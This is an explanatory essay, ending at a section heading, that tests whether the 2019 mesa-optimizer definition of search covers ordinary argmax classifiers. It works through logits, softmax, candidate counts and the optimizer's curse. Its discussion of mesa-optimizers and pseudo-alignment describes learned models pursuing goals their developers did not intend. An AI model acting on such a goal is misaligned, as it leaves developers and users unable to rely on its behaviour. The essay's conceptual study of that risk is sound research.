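# Does every argmax classifier perform search? The triviality objection to generate-and-evaluate definitions

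## What an argmax classifier computes, and how search has been defined

In AI safety research, *search* usually means a computation that generates possible options, scores them and selects one that scores well. For example, a chess program tries out moves and plays the one that leads to the best position. Researchers want to know whether neural networks do something similar internally, because a network that selects its outputs by some criterion may in effect have a goal, perhaps one its developers didn't intend. An ordinary image classifier that labels photographs "cat" or "dog" gives every label a score and outputs the label with the highest one. According to the *triviality objection*, this is enough to satisfy the usual definition of search, so the definition includes systems that researchers meant to exclude.

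### From image to label

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) give the example of a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels. At three numbers per pixel, the picture is a list of 30,000 numbers, which the network has to map to an output that stands for "cat" or "dog". The network is built from layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights, adds a second vector called the bias, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and passes the result to the next layer. Training sets the weights and biases. One run from input to output is a *forward pass*.

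The objection concerns the end of that run. Write h for the hidden vector that reaches the final layer. That layer has a weight matrix W, with one row for each class, and a bias vector b. It computes

z = Wh + b

The entries of z are the *logits*, the raw scores of the classes. The logit for class i is zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is row i of W. The dot product multiplies corresponding entries and sums the results, so one can think of each row as a template and the logit as a measure of how well h fits it. The number of classes equals the number of rows in W and is the same for every input.

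*Softmax* then turns the logits into probabilities. For n classes, the probability of class i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Every exponential is positive and the denominator is their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The last operation, *argmax*, returns the class with the highest value.

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3 as an example. The table below adds a toy final layer, with invented weights, that produces these logits from the hidden vector h = (2, 1).

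| Class | Row of W | Bias | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.5, 0.2) | −0.2 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 |
| Chicken | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.1 | 2.2 | 9.03 | 0.69 |
| Dog | (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.10 |

The network outputs "chicken", and would do so without softmax. The exponential function is strictly increasing, and dividing all the exponentials by the same positive sum does not change their order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. Dive into Deep Learning points out that a user who needs only the top class can skip the exponentials and take the argmax of the logits directly.

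Softmax also gives the same output when a constant is added to every logit. Adding 100 multiplies every exponential by exp(100), and the factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Hanada uses this identity to keep the exponentials from overflowing, by subtracting the largest logit from all of them. It also means that the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a logit of 2.2 by itself carries no information about probability.

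Training uses softmax because the usual objective for classifiers, the cross-entropy loss, requires probabilities. When each image has a single correct label, the loss on an image is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that label. In the toy case, the loss is 0.37 if the picture shows a chicken and 2.27 if it shows a dog. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts in the direction that lowers this loss. Computing the loss requires the correct label, which a classifier in use does not have. Its forward pass computes logits and does not measure whether the answer is right.

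### The 2019 definition

The definition at issue comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper calls a system an optimizer if it is "internally searching through a search space" and "looking for those elements that score high according to some objective function". The definition also requires the system to represent this function explicitly. The paper calls a trained model that is itself an optimizer a *mesa-optimizer*, and the training process that produces it, typically gradient descent, the *base optimizer*.

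The space may consist of outputs, policies, plans, strategies "or similar", and a class label is an output. The definition sets no minimum size for the space. The condition on the objective is less clear. The main text uses "explicitly represented" but the glossary uses "internally-represented", and a network could contain an objective that isn't written out as a separate, readable part. The paper's two examples of optimizers are learning algorithms, which search through possible parameters of a model, and planning algorithms, which search through possible plans. The paper also points to TreeQN, a reinforcement learning system whose designers built a tree search over predicted future states into the network.

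All this explains "optimizer" in terms of "searching" but doesn't explain searching itself. Search is usually defined as generating candidates, scoring them and selecting by score. This is the *generate-and-evaluate definition*. A *candidate* is anything the process could select, such as a move, a plan or a class, and the *evaluator* is the part of the process that scores candidates. In February 2021, on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Evan Hubinger similarly described a model that has a large space of things and selects among them by some criterion. Alex Mallen, in a small experiment on language models, reduced this to computing a value for each candidate and taking the argmax.

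Hubinger and colleagues explicitly based their definition on a system's internal structure, meaning the algorithm it runs, and not on its input-output behaviour. In their example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle very reliably, but it runs no algorithm that looks for ways to do so. The optimizer is the person who considered possible designs and chose one that worked.

Hubinger and colleagues had good reason to restrict their definition to a system's internals, because any behaviour can be described as maximizing some objective. They also defined a *behavioural objective*, the objective a system appears to pursue when one looks only at what it does, and conceded that arguably every system has one, even a brick or a bottle cap. One can always write down an objective that gives 1 for whatever the system in fact does and 0 for anything else. The system maximizes this objective perfectly,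 but describing it this way tells us nothing new. The triviality objection is awkward for the definition because it raises a similar problem for the internal criterion.

The paper deals with classifiers in one sentence, directly after the bottle cap example. It says that training optimizes image classifiers for low error, but that the classifiers "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". "In general" leaves room for exceptions. The paper relies on the analogy with the bottle cap and does not go through the logits and the argmax to show which part of the definition a classifier fails to meet. The analogy is also weaker than it looks, because a classifier has an internal list of alternatives with a number attached to each, which a bottle cap lacks.

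On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, described to Hubinger a badly written maze program. A variable named as its utility holds the length of the path, and a function named as its maximizer in fact minimizes, so the program finds the shortest route. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of the one its variable names suggest. His appeal to structure therefore concerns the computation that the parts carry out, not their names. By that standard, whether a classifier searches depends on the role its logits play in the network, not on the habit of calling them "scores".

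### Proposing, promoting and acting

Oliver Sourbut has given a finer breakdown of the same idea, under the name *deliberation*. He wanted one scheme that would cover animals, plants, natural selection and bureaucracies as well as software, and he divided a decision into three steps:

- **Propose:** the process generates at least one candidate from its current state. The set of candidates may be fixed or may vary.
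- **Promote:** the process gives the candidates weights. It can evaluate each one separately, or it can compare them with one another, as a sorting procedure does, without computing a score for any of them.
- **Act:** the process turns the weighted candidates into activity. Often it picks one candidate and carries it out, but it may also just shift its effort towards those with more weight.

An ant colony looking for food fits the generate-and-evaluate scheme, though it has no plan. The workers' paths are the proposals. Workers that find food leave chemical trails, which promote some paths over others because more ants follow the stronger trails. No ant has to compare two paths and, unlike argmax, the colony never selects a single winner.

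Sourbut saw that a scheme this broad would cover nearly everything, so he put the trivial cases in their own category. He called a process a *reaction* when there is exactly one candidate, and so nothing for promotion to choose between. A thermostat reacts, since it switches the heating on without comparing that action with any other. A rock also reacts, in a degenerate sense, because it has only one possible behavior. A single step of gradient descent is a reaction too, because the gradient supplies only one direction in which to move the weights. *Proper* deliberation requires at least two candidates. That threshold is definite but very low, and Sourbut himself thought one could argue that a classifier picking one category meets it.

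The scheme also separates a decision from its repetition. A single round of proposing, promoting and acting counts as a deliberation. Sourbut calls a process a *controller* if it persists after acting and repeats these steps, whether or not it weighs more than one candidate in each round. Natural selection is a controller that deliberates, while gradient descent run for many steps is a controller that only reacts. Gradient descent still often finds good solutions because the one direction it proposes at each step is usually a good one.

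### What the definition was for

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to predict which trained models would come to pursue objectives of their own, and behaviour during training is a poor guide to that. On AXRP, Hubinger gave the example of a network trained on small mazes with a green arrow at the exit. In those mazes, a network that heads for the exit acts identically to one that heads for the arrow, but the two go to different places in larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. Similarly, a network that searches for good actions and one that has only accumulated rules of thumb may do equally well in training and then behave very differently in a new situation.

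Which of them training produces depends on its *inductive biases*, the tendency of a training method to favour some internal solutions, such as simpler ones, over others that perform equally well. Hubinger argued that estimating whether those biases favour optimizers requires a description of an optimizer's internal structure. The worry about objectives then follows from the definition. If a model goes through many possibilities and keeps those that satisfy a criterion, it has selected strongly for that criterion, so the criterion needs to be one that people like.

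The 2019 paper contains a toy model of when training should produce optimizers. Suppose that an environment has N different situations, each requiring its own policy. The base optimizer has a total of P bits of optimization power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of possible policies. It can spend this power on tuning the model's responses to each situation, or on building a model that applies x bits of its own whenever it runs. Building such a model costs f(x). The total applied to each situation is then

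(P − f(x)) / N + x

Training must spread its tuning over all N situations, while the model can apply its own x bits to whichever situation it faces. Suppose, for illustration, that f(x) = 10x, so each bit of optimization inside the model uses up 10 bits of tuning. Each situation then loses 10/N bits of tuning and gains one bit of optimization, which is a net loss with five situations and a large net gain with a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that this toy model makes questionable assumptions, and concluded from it only that diverse environments should make training more likely to produce mesa-optimizers.

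A prediction like this is informative only if many trained networks are not optimizers. In the 2021 interview, Hubinger guessed that most systems of the time lacked the relevant structure, probably including OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level. Their behavior was plainly directed at winning, but he expected that internally they used many heuristics and not much search. If a handwritten-digit classifier qualifies as an optimizer and OpenAI Five may not, the definition does not sort systems as he intended.

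Researchers who study the internals of networks hope to find the search process inside a network so they can work out which goal drives it, and perhaps even replace that goal while leaving the network's abilities intact. *Searching for Searching for Search*, which describes this hope, calls the project conceptually fraught, partly because search has no widely accepted definition. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged a similar problem in 2019, writing that without a general and precise definition of "optimizer", it would be hard to tell whether a given model is one.

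They were also unsure how closely search is tied to goals. In a footnote they wrote that their ultimate concern was optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective, and that they were assuming search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives. They considered this assumption reasonable, but wrote that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient" and expected the question to need further work. If search is not sufficient, a system can meet the definition without having a goal that it would carry into new situations. A large enough collection of heuristics might also pursue a dangerous goal without search, if search is not necessary.

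## How the definition comes to include every classifier

Suppose a classifier has three classes, "cat", "dog" and "truck", and a photograph produces the hidden vector h = (2, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, the final layer has no biases.

| Class | Row of W | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0.5) | 1 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.61 |
| Dog | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 2 | 7.39 | 0.37 |
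| Truck | (−1, 1) | −1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = −1 | 0.37 | 0.02 |

The argmax is "cat". According to the triviality objection, these few sums already satisfy every clause of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition.

### Clause by clause

| Clause of the definition | Part of the classifier | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| A search space of possible outputs | The set of classes | Cat, dog, truck |
| An objective function | The function that gives each class its logit | Cat 2.5, dog 2, truck −1 |
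| Explicit representation within the system | The logit vector, and the weights that produce it | (2.5, 2, −1) |
| Searching through the space | Computing a logit for every class | Three dot products |
| Looking for elements that score high | Argmax | 2.5 is the largest, so "cat" |

Some of these matches are closer than others. The logits depend on h, so the objective function changes from one photograph to the next, which one might not expect of an objective. The scores that a chess program gives to moves also change with the position on the board. In both cases the rule that produces the scores stays fixed, and the classifier's rule is in its weights.

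The classifier meets the condition of explicit representation most easily. A function defined on three candidates is just a list of three values, and the logit vector is that list. An objective over an endless variety of plans can exist inside a network only as a formula or procedure, which researchers may have trouble finding. A classifier therefore meets this condition better than a learned planner would, since the planner's objective could be spread over many layers.

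The classifier fits the generation requirement least well. The generate-and-evaluate definition requires a process to generate its candidates, but the classifier doesn't create the class "truck" while it runs. The row for "truck" has been in W since the engineers set up the network. The forward pass generates candidates only in the sense that the final layer computes an entry for every class, which brings each class into the comparison. The 2019 wording doesn't seem to require more, since its phrase is "searching through a search space" and one can search through a space that someone else has listed.

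If the classifier is an optimizer, the rest of the paper's vocabulary applies to it too. Gradient descent produced it, so it is a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues define the *mesa-objective* as "whatever criterion the mesa-optimizer is using to select between different possible outputs", and for a classifier this criterion is the logit. They call a mesa-optimizer *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the training objective on past training data but not reliably on new data. In their example, an agent trained where every door is red might later pass by blue doors and navigate reliably to other red objects. Similarly, a classifier that labels photographs "door" or "no door" and has seen only red doors may well answer "no door" when shown a blue one. The definition makes this ordinary classification error a case of pseudo-alignment, like the agent's trip to the wrong object.

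The two failures differ in practice. The agent can still navigate but uses that ability for the wrong goal, which is why Hubinger and colleagues consider pseudo-alignment dangerous. The classifier has no comparable ability, because without its logits its "search" is only a procedure for finding the larger of two numbers.

Whether a network counts as an optimizer also depends on how engineers format its output. Suppose they want to estimate people's ages from photographs. If the last layer produces a single number, such as 41.3, there are no rival candidates, so there is no search. If the last layer instead produces a logit for each year from 0 to 100, and the program reports the year with the highest logit, the network counts as an optimizer. The two networks could be identical up to the last layer and give nearly the same answers. Sourbut's (2022) series of posts, *Breaking Down Goal-Directed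 Behaviour*, draws a similar line for systems trained by reinforcement learning. In his account, a system that scores a fixed list of actions and picks one deliberates in a very basic way, while a system that draws an action directly from a learned distribution over a continuous range only reacts.

Very small networks also meet the definition. *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks from the Alignment Research Center, includes a family trained to output the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. These networks compute one logit for each position, without bias terms, and output the position with the largest logit. One of them has two hidden units and takes two numbers as input, so it has ten weights and its task is to give the position of the smaller number.

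It is easy to find ten weights by hand that do this, though training may arrive at others. The input weights are 1 and −1. The recurrent weights, which carry the hidden vector from one step to the next, have rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The output weights copy the two hidden units to the two logits. The network also uses *ReLU*, a function that leaves positive numbers as they are and replaces negative numbers with 0. Given the numbers 3 and 5, it runs as follows:

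1. The first number gives (3, −3), which ReLU turns into (3, 0).
2. The recurrent weights turn this into (−3, 3). Adding (5, −5) for the second number gives (2, −2), which ReLU turns into (2, 0).
3. The logits are therefore 2 and 0, and the argmax is the first position, where the 3 was.

The network subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign. Under the definition, this counts as searching a space of two positions for the one that scores highest on an explicitly represented objective, which is how far the number at that position is below the other number.

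### Three versions of the objection

The same reasoning can support claims of very different strength. In the *classifier version*, every argmax classifier performs search. The *component version* extends this to every softmax or maximum inside a network. In the *universal version*, any function can count as a search.

The component version covers much of the machinery of current language models. These models are transformers, networks that process text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer contains many *attention heads*, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes a score for every earlier position, applies softmax to the scores, and uses the results as weights in an average of what those positions contain. The positions are the candidates, and a head usually spreads its weight over several of them. It therefore fits Sourbut's looser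 scheme, which lets a process shift its effort between candidates, more clearly than a definition that requires a single choice.

Expert routing meets even the stricter kind of definition. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many alternative blocks, called experts. A small router scores each expert and sends the token only to the one or few with the highest scores. The model therefore scores options and then selects among them in the middle of the network, many times for each token.

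Even ReLU qualifies as search under some descriptions. One can describe it as picking the larger of two candidates, zero and its input, or as looking through all the non-negative numbers and returning the one closest to its input. For an input of 3 that number is 3, and for an input of −2 it is 0. The second description gives ReLU an infinite search space and an objective function, although a computer carries it out with a single comparison. The ten-weight network above applies ReLU to two hidden units at each of two steps, so on this view it performs four searches before its argmax.

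Hubinger and colleagues partly answer the component version. They warn that a mesa-optimizer is a network that itself implements an optimization process, not a subsystem or "emergent subagent" inside one. An attention head selects positions to read from and a router selects experts, but neither selects among the network's possible outputs, so neither gives the network as a whole a mesa-objective in the sense quoted above. This is hard to turn into a general rule, because a network that plans may search over long plans and output only the first move, and its candidates are not outputs either. The component version causes the most trouble for researchers who look for search inside networks. If they treat any scoring followed by selection as a sign of search, they will find it in every layer of a transformer.

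The universal version does not require the network to contain scores. For any function f and input x, we can assign a score of 1 to f(x) and 0 to every other possible output. The argmax of these scores is f(x), so a search process can reproduce the function exactly. For 6 × 7, 42 gets a score of 1 and every other number gets 0. A commenter made this argument in an online discussion about whether sampling from a probability distribution amounts to an argmax search.

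Another participant in that discussion, who had proposed a different translation between sampling and argmax, replied that the indicator scores (the ones and zeros) achieve much less. The proposed translation was meant to extend standard arguments about argmax to a process that doesn't look like argmax, and the indicator scores don't extend any of those arguments.

### Scores that come before the answer

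The commenter's construction, which gives the actual output a score of 1 and every other output a score of 0, is the one that Hubinger and colleagues applied to the bottle cap. Their appeal to internal structure deals with both, because the scores exist only in the description. A calculator that returns 42 has not given 41 a score of 0, and a bottle cap does not compare its behaviour with alternatives. Whoever writes down the scores must already know the answer to decide which output gets the 1. A definition that requires the system itself to represent and use an objective therefore excludes the calculator and the bottle cap.

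This defence does not work for the classifier, where the order is reversed. The network first computes 2.5, 2 and −1 from the photograph, and argmax then produces the answer from those numbers. An experimenter can confirm that the logits affect the answer by raising the one for "dog" from 2 to 2.6, which changes the output to "dog". The experimenter cannot do the same with the zero that an outside observer has assigned to 41.

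The difference does not depend on the values of the scores. Multiplying the three logits by ten gives 25, 20 and −10, and the probabilities become about 0.993, 0.007 and practically zero. Larger multiples bring the probabilities as close as one likes to 1, 0 and 0, the indicator scores for "cat". The output stays the same, and the classifier still computes the scores from the photograph and the answer from the scores.

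The classifier version also passes the test that at least one standard argument about argmax must carry over. The *optimizer's curse* is that a process that picks the option with the highest estimate tends to pick one whose estimate is too high, because upward errors make an option more likely to be picked. If the logit for each class contains some error, the winning class is more likely than the others to have an upward error. Indicator scores contain no such errors, because the answer itself determines them. Calling a classifier an argmax process is therefore informative, although with three classes the effect may be small.

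The internal criterion can exclude systems that have no scores, but it cannot by itself exclude systems in which the scoring and selecting are trivial. Suppose a programmer takes the universal version literally and writes a calculator that works out 6 × 7, gives each whole number from 1 to 100 a score of 1 if it equals the result and 0 if it doesn't, and returns the number with the highest score. This program generates candidates, scores them and selects by score. The scores exist inside it, and altering one would alter the output. It therefore satisfies the definition, while an ordinary calculator does not, even though the extra loop contributes nothing to finding the answer.

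### What has been said about classifiers

Most people who have met this problem have dealt with it only in passing. Sourbut came closest to accepting that classifiers search when he remarked that one could make a case for counting them as deliberating. The case follows fairly naturally from his scheme, since his examples of the weights that promote candidates include the logits that reinforcement learning systems give to actions. In the same series, however, he wrote that most current predictive systems are only reactions. The two remarks can both be right if "most predictive systems" excludes classifiers, or if the second remark describes the layers before the last, where the network processes one image and there may be no alternatives to compare. Sourbut did not make clear which he meant.

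*Searching for Search*, by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, starts from Alex Flint's behavioural definition of an optimizing system as one that moves reliably towards a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed. Kees and janus considered applying this idea to the computation inside a network. An image classifier starts from an enormous variety of images, full of noise and irrelevant detail, and narrows them layer by layer to a distribution concentrated on one class. It converges on a small target, yet Kees and janus observed that there "seems to be a sense" that this is not the kind of optimization that worries people.

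They reported this as a shared intuition and gave no argument for it. They then turned to the 2019 definition, which in their view has the advantage that everyone can point to clear examples of search, such as the tree search in game-playing programs. They did not check whether the image classifier also meets that definition. The clause-by-clause comparison suggests that it does, so moving from convergence to search does not remove the unwanted case. It only changes the source of the problem from the narrowing across all the layers to the comparison at the end.

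A language model's last layer is a classifier whose classes are the tokens in its vocabulary, and the model writes text one token at a time. The most direct exchange about whether this is search appears in the comments on *Searching for Searching for Search*. A reader argued that language models already perform search, since at every step they evaluate all the tokens and choose the one that seems most probable. The reader distinguished this from search across many tokens, as when a user asks a model to come up with ten options, rate them and select the best. Rubi Hudson, who wrote the post and whose own definition of search requires iteration, was agnostic about whether language models search internally but rejected the reader's argument. In Hudson's view, the relevant search would be over distributions of tokens, not over the token finally chosen, and producing a single distribution requires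 no search.

### Searching over distributions

Hudson's reply, applied to the three-class example, is that the network's real output is the distribution (0.61, 0.37, 0.02). The network computes only this distribution, so it has no alternatives to select from. The reply is attractive because it would exempt both language models and classifiers from the definition without adding a condition to it.

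A well-known identity seems to count against it, because softmax is itself the solution to a maximization problem over distributions. Let q be any distribution over the classes, with qᵢ the probability of class i. Its expected score is the average of the logits, weighted by these probabilities. Its *entropy*, H(q) = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, measures how spread out it is. The entropy is zero if one class has all the probability and is greatest if all classes are equally likely. Softmax gives the distribution with the highest possible value of

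G(q) = Σ qᵢzᵢ + H(q)

Here are four distributions for the example:

| Cat, dog, truck | Expected score | Entropy | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of cat: 1, 0, 0 | 2.50 | 0 | 2.50 |
| All equal: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.17 | 1.10 | 2.27 |
| Cat or dog: 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.94 |
| Softmax: 0.61, 0.37, 0.02 | 2.25 | 0.74 | 2.99 |

To see why no distribution can do better, write Z for the sum of the exponentials, which is 19.94 in the example. Softmax sets pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Z, so zᵢ = ln pᵢ + ln Z. Substituting this into G gives

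G(q) = ln Z − Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The sum on the right is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of q from p, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. The highest value of G is therefore ln Z, and only softmax reaches it. In the example, ln 19.94 is about 2.99, which matches the last row of the table.

So one can describe the network as finding the best element of an infinite space, by an objective that rewards high scores and penalizes overconfidence. This description is more informative than the one with indicator scores, since G can be written down without knowing the answer. Hudson's reply still applies, because the network never computes G for any distribution, including the one it produces. It takes three exponentials and divides each by their sum. The other three distributions in the table are used only in the proof. By the structural standard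 of the 2019 paper, the network does not perform search, for the same reason that ReLU does not search the non-negative numbers when it replaces −2 with 0.

The online discussion that produced the indicator argument also contained a more general form of the identity. One participant considered choosing a distribution to maximize expected utility minus its divergence from some starting distribution. The best choice multiplies each starting probability by the exponential of the utility, then rescales the results to sum to one. If the starting distribution is uniform and the utilities are logits, this is softmax. The participant took this result as evidence that sampling from a conditional distribution is basically an argmax search in which departing from the starting distribution is penalized.

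Another participant accepted the mathematics but not that conclusion. Maximizing over distributions yields a distribution, while an argmax search over samples yields a single best sample. In the three-class example, an argmax over classes returns "cat" every time, whereas drawing from the softmax distribution returns "dog" in 37% of cases. A further comment illustrated how much this could matter for longer texts, using the example of having the language model GPT-3 write an essay praising a company. Sampling five essays and keeping the most positive should give a reasonable result. Scoring every possible essay by a combination of positive tone and probability, then choosing the highest-scoring one, would more likely give the word "good" repeated hundreds of times. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result, but it gives a good reason to distinguish the two kinds of maximization.

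However, Hudson's reply does not cover the argmax classifier, which outputs a class by comparing the scores of all the classes. To apply the reply, one would have to say that the classifier ends with its distribution and that the argmax belongs to another system. With language models, the verdict would then depend on how operators set the software to choose tokens. The same trained weights would belong to a search process if the software always took the most probable token, but not if it drew tokens at random according to their probabilities.

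Even this distinction is not firm, because a programmer can also sample tokens with an argmax. The Gumbel-max trick adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. This selects each token with exactly its softmax probability, so a user could not tell from the text which method the software used.

It would be odd if a system counted as searching only when it made the final comparison itself. A chess program might follow every legal move many turns ahead, print a score for each and leave the player to pick the highest. Few people would deny that this program had searched. It seems to differ from a classifier in the work done to compute the scores, since picking the largest is equally easy for both.

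## Requiring many candidates

A chess program may compare millions of positions, while a cat-or-dog classifier compares two labels. The simplest repair to the definition is to require a minimum number of candidates. A weak version requires at least two, and a strong version requires a large number.

### At least two

Sourbut's distinction between reactions and proper deliberation is the weak version of the requirement for many candidates. A classifier that gives "cat" a logit of 2.5 and "dog" a logit of 2 meets this version because it has two candidates.

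Abram Demski drew a related distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), partly in response to Hubinger and colleagues. A *selection* process can try any element of its space and get feedback on how good it is, and only the final output matters. A *control* process gets a single attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies one path, and each correction affects which paths remain open to it. The alternative paths exist only in an observer's analysis of what else the missile could have done. Demski observed that Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition covers selection but not control. He doubted that this was the right choice, because a powerful controller could also be badly misaligned.

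The classifier falls on the selection side. Demski considered arranging processes by the resources needed to evaluate an option. If evaluation takes far too many, a process has to output one option and try to make it a good one. At the other extreme, evaluation takes so few that a process can check every option and output the maximum directly, as an argmax classifier does. Demski did not accept this as a full definition, since a thermostat with perfect information about the temperature would still be a controller. But the classifier also fits another mark of selection, that looking at one option does not change how good the others are. The only reservation that applies to it is that selection in a single pass, as by a filter, has limited power to optimize.

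### The thermostat's two options

Demski pointed out that real thermostats explicitly represent their target temperature. They therefore have something like an explicit objective, so whether they search depends on whether they have candidates.

Suppose a thermostat's target is 20 degrees. The usual description is a rule: heat if the room is below 20 degrees, otherwise don't. One can also describe the thermostat as searching through two options, "up" and "down". If the room's temperature is T, let "up" score 20 − T and "down" score T − 20. At 18 degrees the scores are 2 and −2, so the search returns "up".

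In a mechanical thermostat, where a metal strip bends with the temperature and closes a contact, these scores exist only in the description. A digital thermostat could compute both scores and pick the larger, and it would pass the weak test even though it would heat the room just as the mechanical one does.

Two-class classifiers also come in two forms. In the example with h = (2, 1), the row for "cat" is (1, 0.5) and the row for "dog" is (0.5, 1). An engineer can replace both rows with their difference, (0.5, −0.5), so that the network outputs "cat" whenever the single result is positive. For this h, the result is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which is the difference between the two original logits. The two networks label every photograph the same way, but only the first computes a score for each class. The second compares one number with a threshold, as a thermostat does.

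In the post *Deliberation Everywhere*, Sourbut counts two proposals when a parliament votes on a single motion, because members can pass it or leave things as they are. Counted this way, a thermostat also has two proposals, to switch the heating on or not. But Sourbut classes the thermostat as a reaction, so an alternative counts only if the process weighs it. The two-logit classifier weighs both classes, if computing a number for each is enough.

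### Measuring a choice in bits

Hubinger's remarks on AXRP suggest a stronger requirement, since his worry about objectives depended on "a large amount of selection" going into a model's output. Choosing between two labels involves very little selection.

One can measure the amount in *bits*, each of which halves the set of candidates. Picking one of N candidates takes log₂ N bits, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 10 for 1,000.

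Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a more general measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It is log₂(1/p), where p is the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes gives p = 2/8, or 2 bits. Argmax always returns the top candidate, so unless there is a tie, p is 1/N and the result is log₂ N again.

A commenter objected that Yudkowsky's measure ignores how many trials a process needed and seems to reflect mainly the size of the problem space. For argmax, the measure depends only on the number of classes. A 1,000-class network with random weights also outputs the class with the highest logit, so it achieves the same 10 bits as a trained network when each is measured by its own logits.

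The definition of search concerns a process's own criterion, which for a classifier is the logit, so it rules out ranking the classes by correctness instead. Ranking by correctness would separate the two networks. A right answer would score 10 bits and a wrong one 0, because every class is at least as good as a wrong one. A network that is right 90% of the time would average 9 bits, and one that guesses would average 0.01.

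### How large classifiers get

If 10 bits is not enough, the last layers of language models are much larger classifiers. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) traces the growth of their vocabularies from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 for OpenAI's gpt-oss, and *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (2026) lists 248,044 for Qwen 3.6.

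*Extreme classification* uses even more labels. In tagging, recommending products and matching search queries to advertisements, every tag, product or advertisement can be a label. In *HASTE*, Ullah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers with between 670,000 and 8.6 million labels. The last layer works the same way as one for cats and dogs, but it needs much more memory. With 8.6 million labels, training a standard last layer took up to 106 GiB. They reduced this to 12.5 GiB, mainly by connecting most labels to only a small part of the features.

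| Choice | Candidates | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class classifier | 2 | 1 |
| First move in chess | 20 | 4.3 |
| 1,000-class image classifier | 1,000 | 10.0 |
| Next token, GPT-2 | about 50,000 | 15.6 |
| Next token, Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 18.0 |
| Extreme classifier | 8.6 million | 23.0 |

The figures for language models depend partly on how engineers divide up text. Some models output single bytes, which have 256 possible values, so each choice is 8 bits. Under a 10-bit minimum, Gemma 3's last layer would count as searching but a byte-level model's would not, even if both models wrote identical sentences.

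Adding up the choices in a sentence does not help, because it reverses the order: a model with a large vocabulary has more bits per choice than a byte-level model, but fewer per sentence. Suppose that tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 cover four bytes on average. A sentence of 100 bytes then takes 25 choices of 17 bits, or 425 bits, while a byte-level model needs 100 choices of 8 bits, or 800 bits. Schaeffer and Koyejo found that the number of bits per byte varies with the vocabulary even for untrained models, which give every token about the same probability. On English web text, it was lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens.

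The number of candidates does matter for safety in one way, because the optimizer's curse gets worse as the number grows. Suppose all candidates are equally good and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The winning score is then too high by 0.56 on average with two candidates, by 3.2 with 1,000 and by 4.9 with a million. This partly supports Hubinger's emphasis on large spaces, but the calculation is the same whether the candidates are labels or plans.

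### Huge spaces and tiny ones

A *segmentation network* labels every pixel of an image, for example to mark which parts of a street scene are road, car or pedestrian. A 512 by 512 image has 262,144 pixels, so with 21 classes the network has 21^262144 possible outputs, a number with about 346,600 digits. Each pixel contributes log₂ 21 ≈ 4.39 bits, for a total of about 1.15 million bits. By this count, the network searches a far larger space than any classifier in the table.

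The network chooses each pixel's label with a separate argmax over 21 logits, for a total of 262,144 argmaxes. If the score of a whole labelling is defined as the sum of the logits it uses, the network's output is the best of all 21^262144 labellings. No term in the sum links one pixel to another, so the best label for each pixel is also part of the best labelling of the image, and the network never has to evaluate a whole labelling.

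This shortcut fails once the score includes links between pixels. Suppose an image has two neighbouring pixels with these logits:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Left pixel | 2 | 1 |
| Right pixel | 1 | 1.5 |

Taking the argmax for each pixel separately gives "cat, dog", with a total of 3.5. If we subtract 1 whenever neighbouring pixels have different labels, because objects usually cover more than one pixel, the total for "cat, dog" falls to 2.5, and "cat, cat" becomes the best at 3. The space still has four elements, or 2 bits, just as in the easier problem, but finding the best one now requires considering both pixels together.

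The number of candidates can also mislead when it is small. Suppose a transport ministry has two possible routes for a railway. Its staff spend a year forecasting the costs, traffic and flood risks of each, and then the ministry picks the better one. This is a 1-bit choice, the same as a spam filter's decision about one email, but it compares plans by their expected results, which is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues worried about than labelling pixels is.

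One could reply that the two routes came from a huge number of possible ones. *Searching for Search* supports counting those, since it describes the large space that a search narrows down as generally implicit in the problem statement. But then most of the selection happened when someone drew up the two routes. If a consultant supplied both, the ministry itself still contributed 1 bit of selection.

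### Counting only the candidates that get a score

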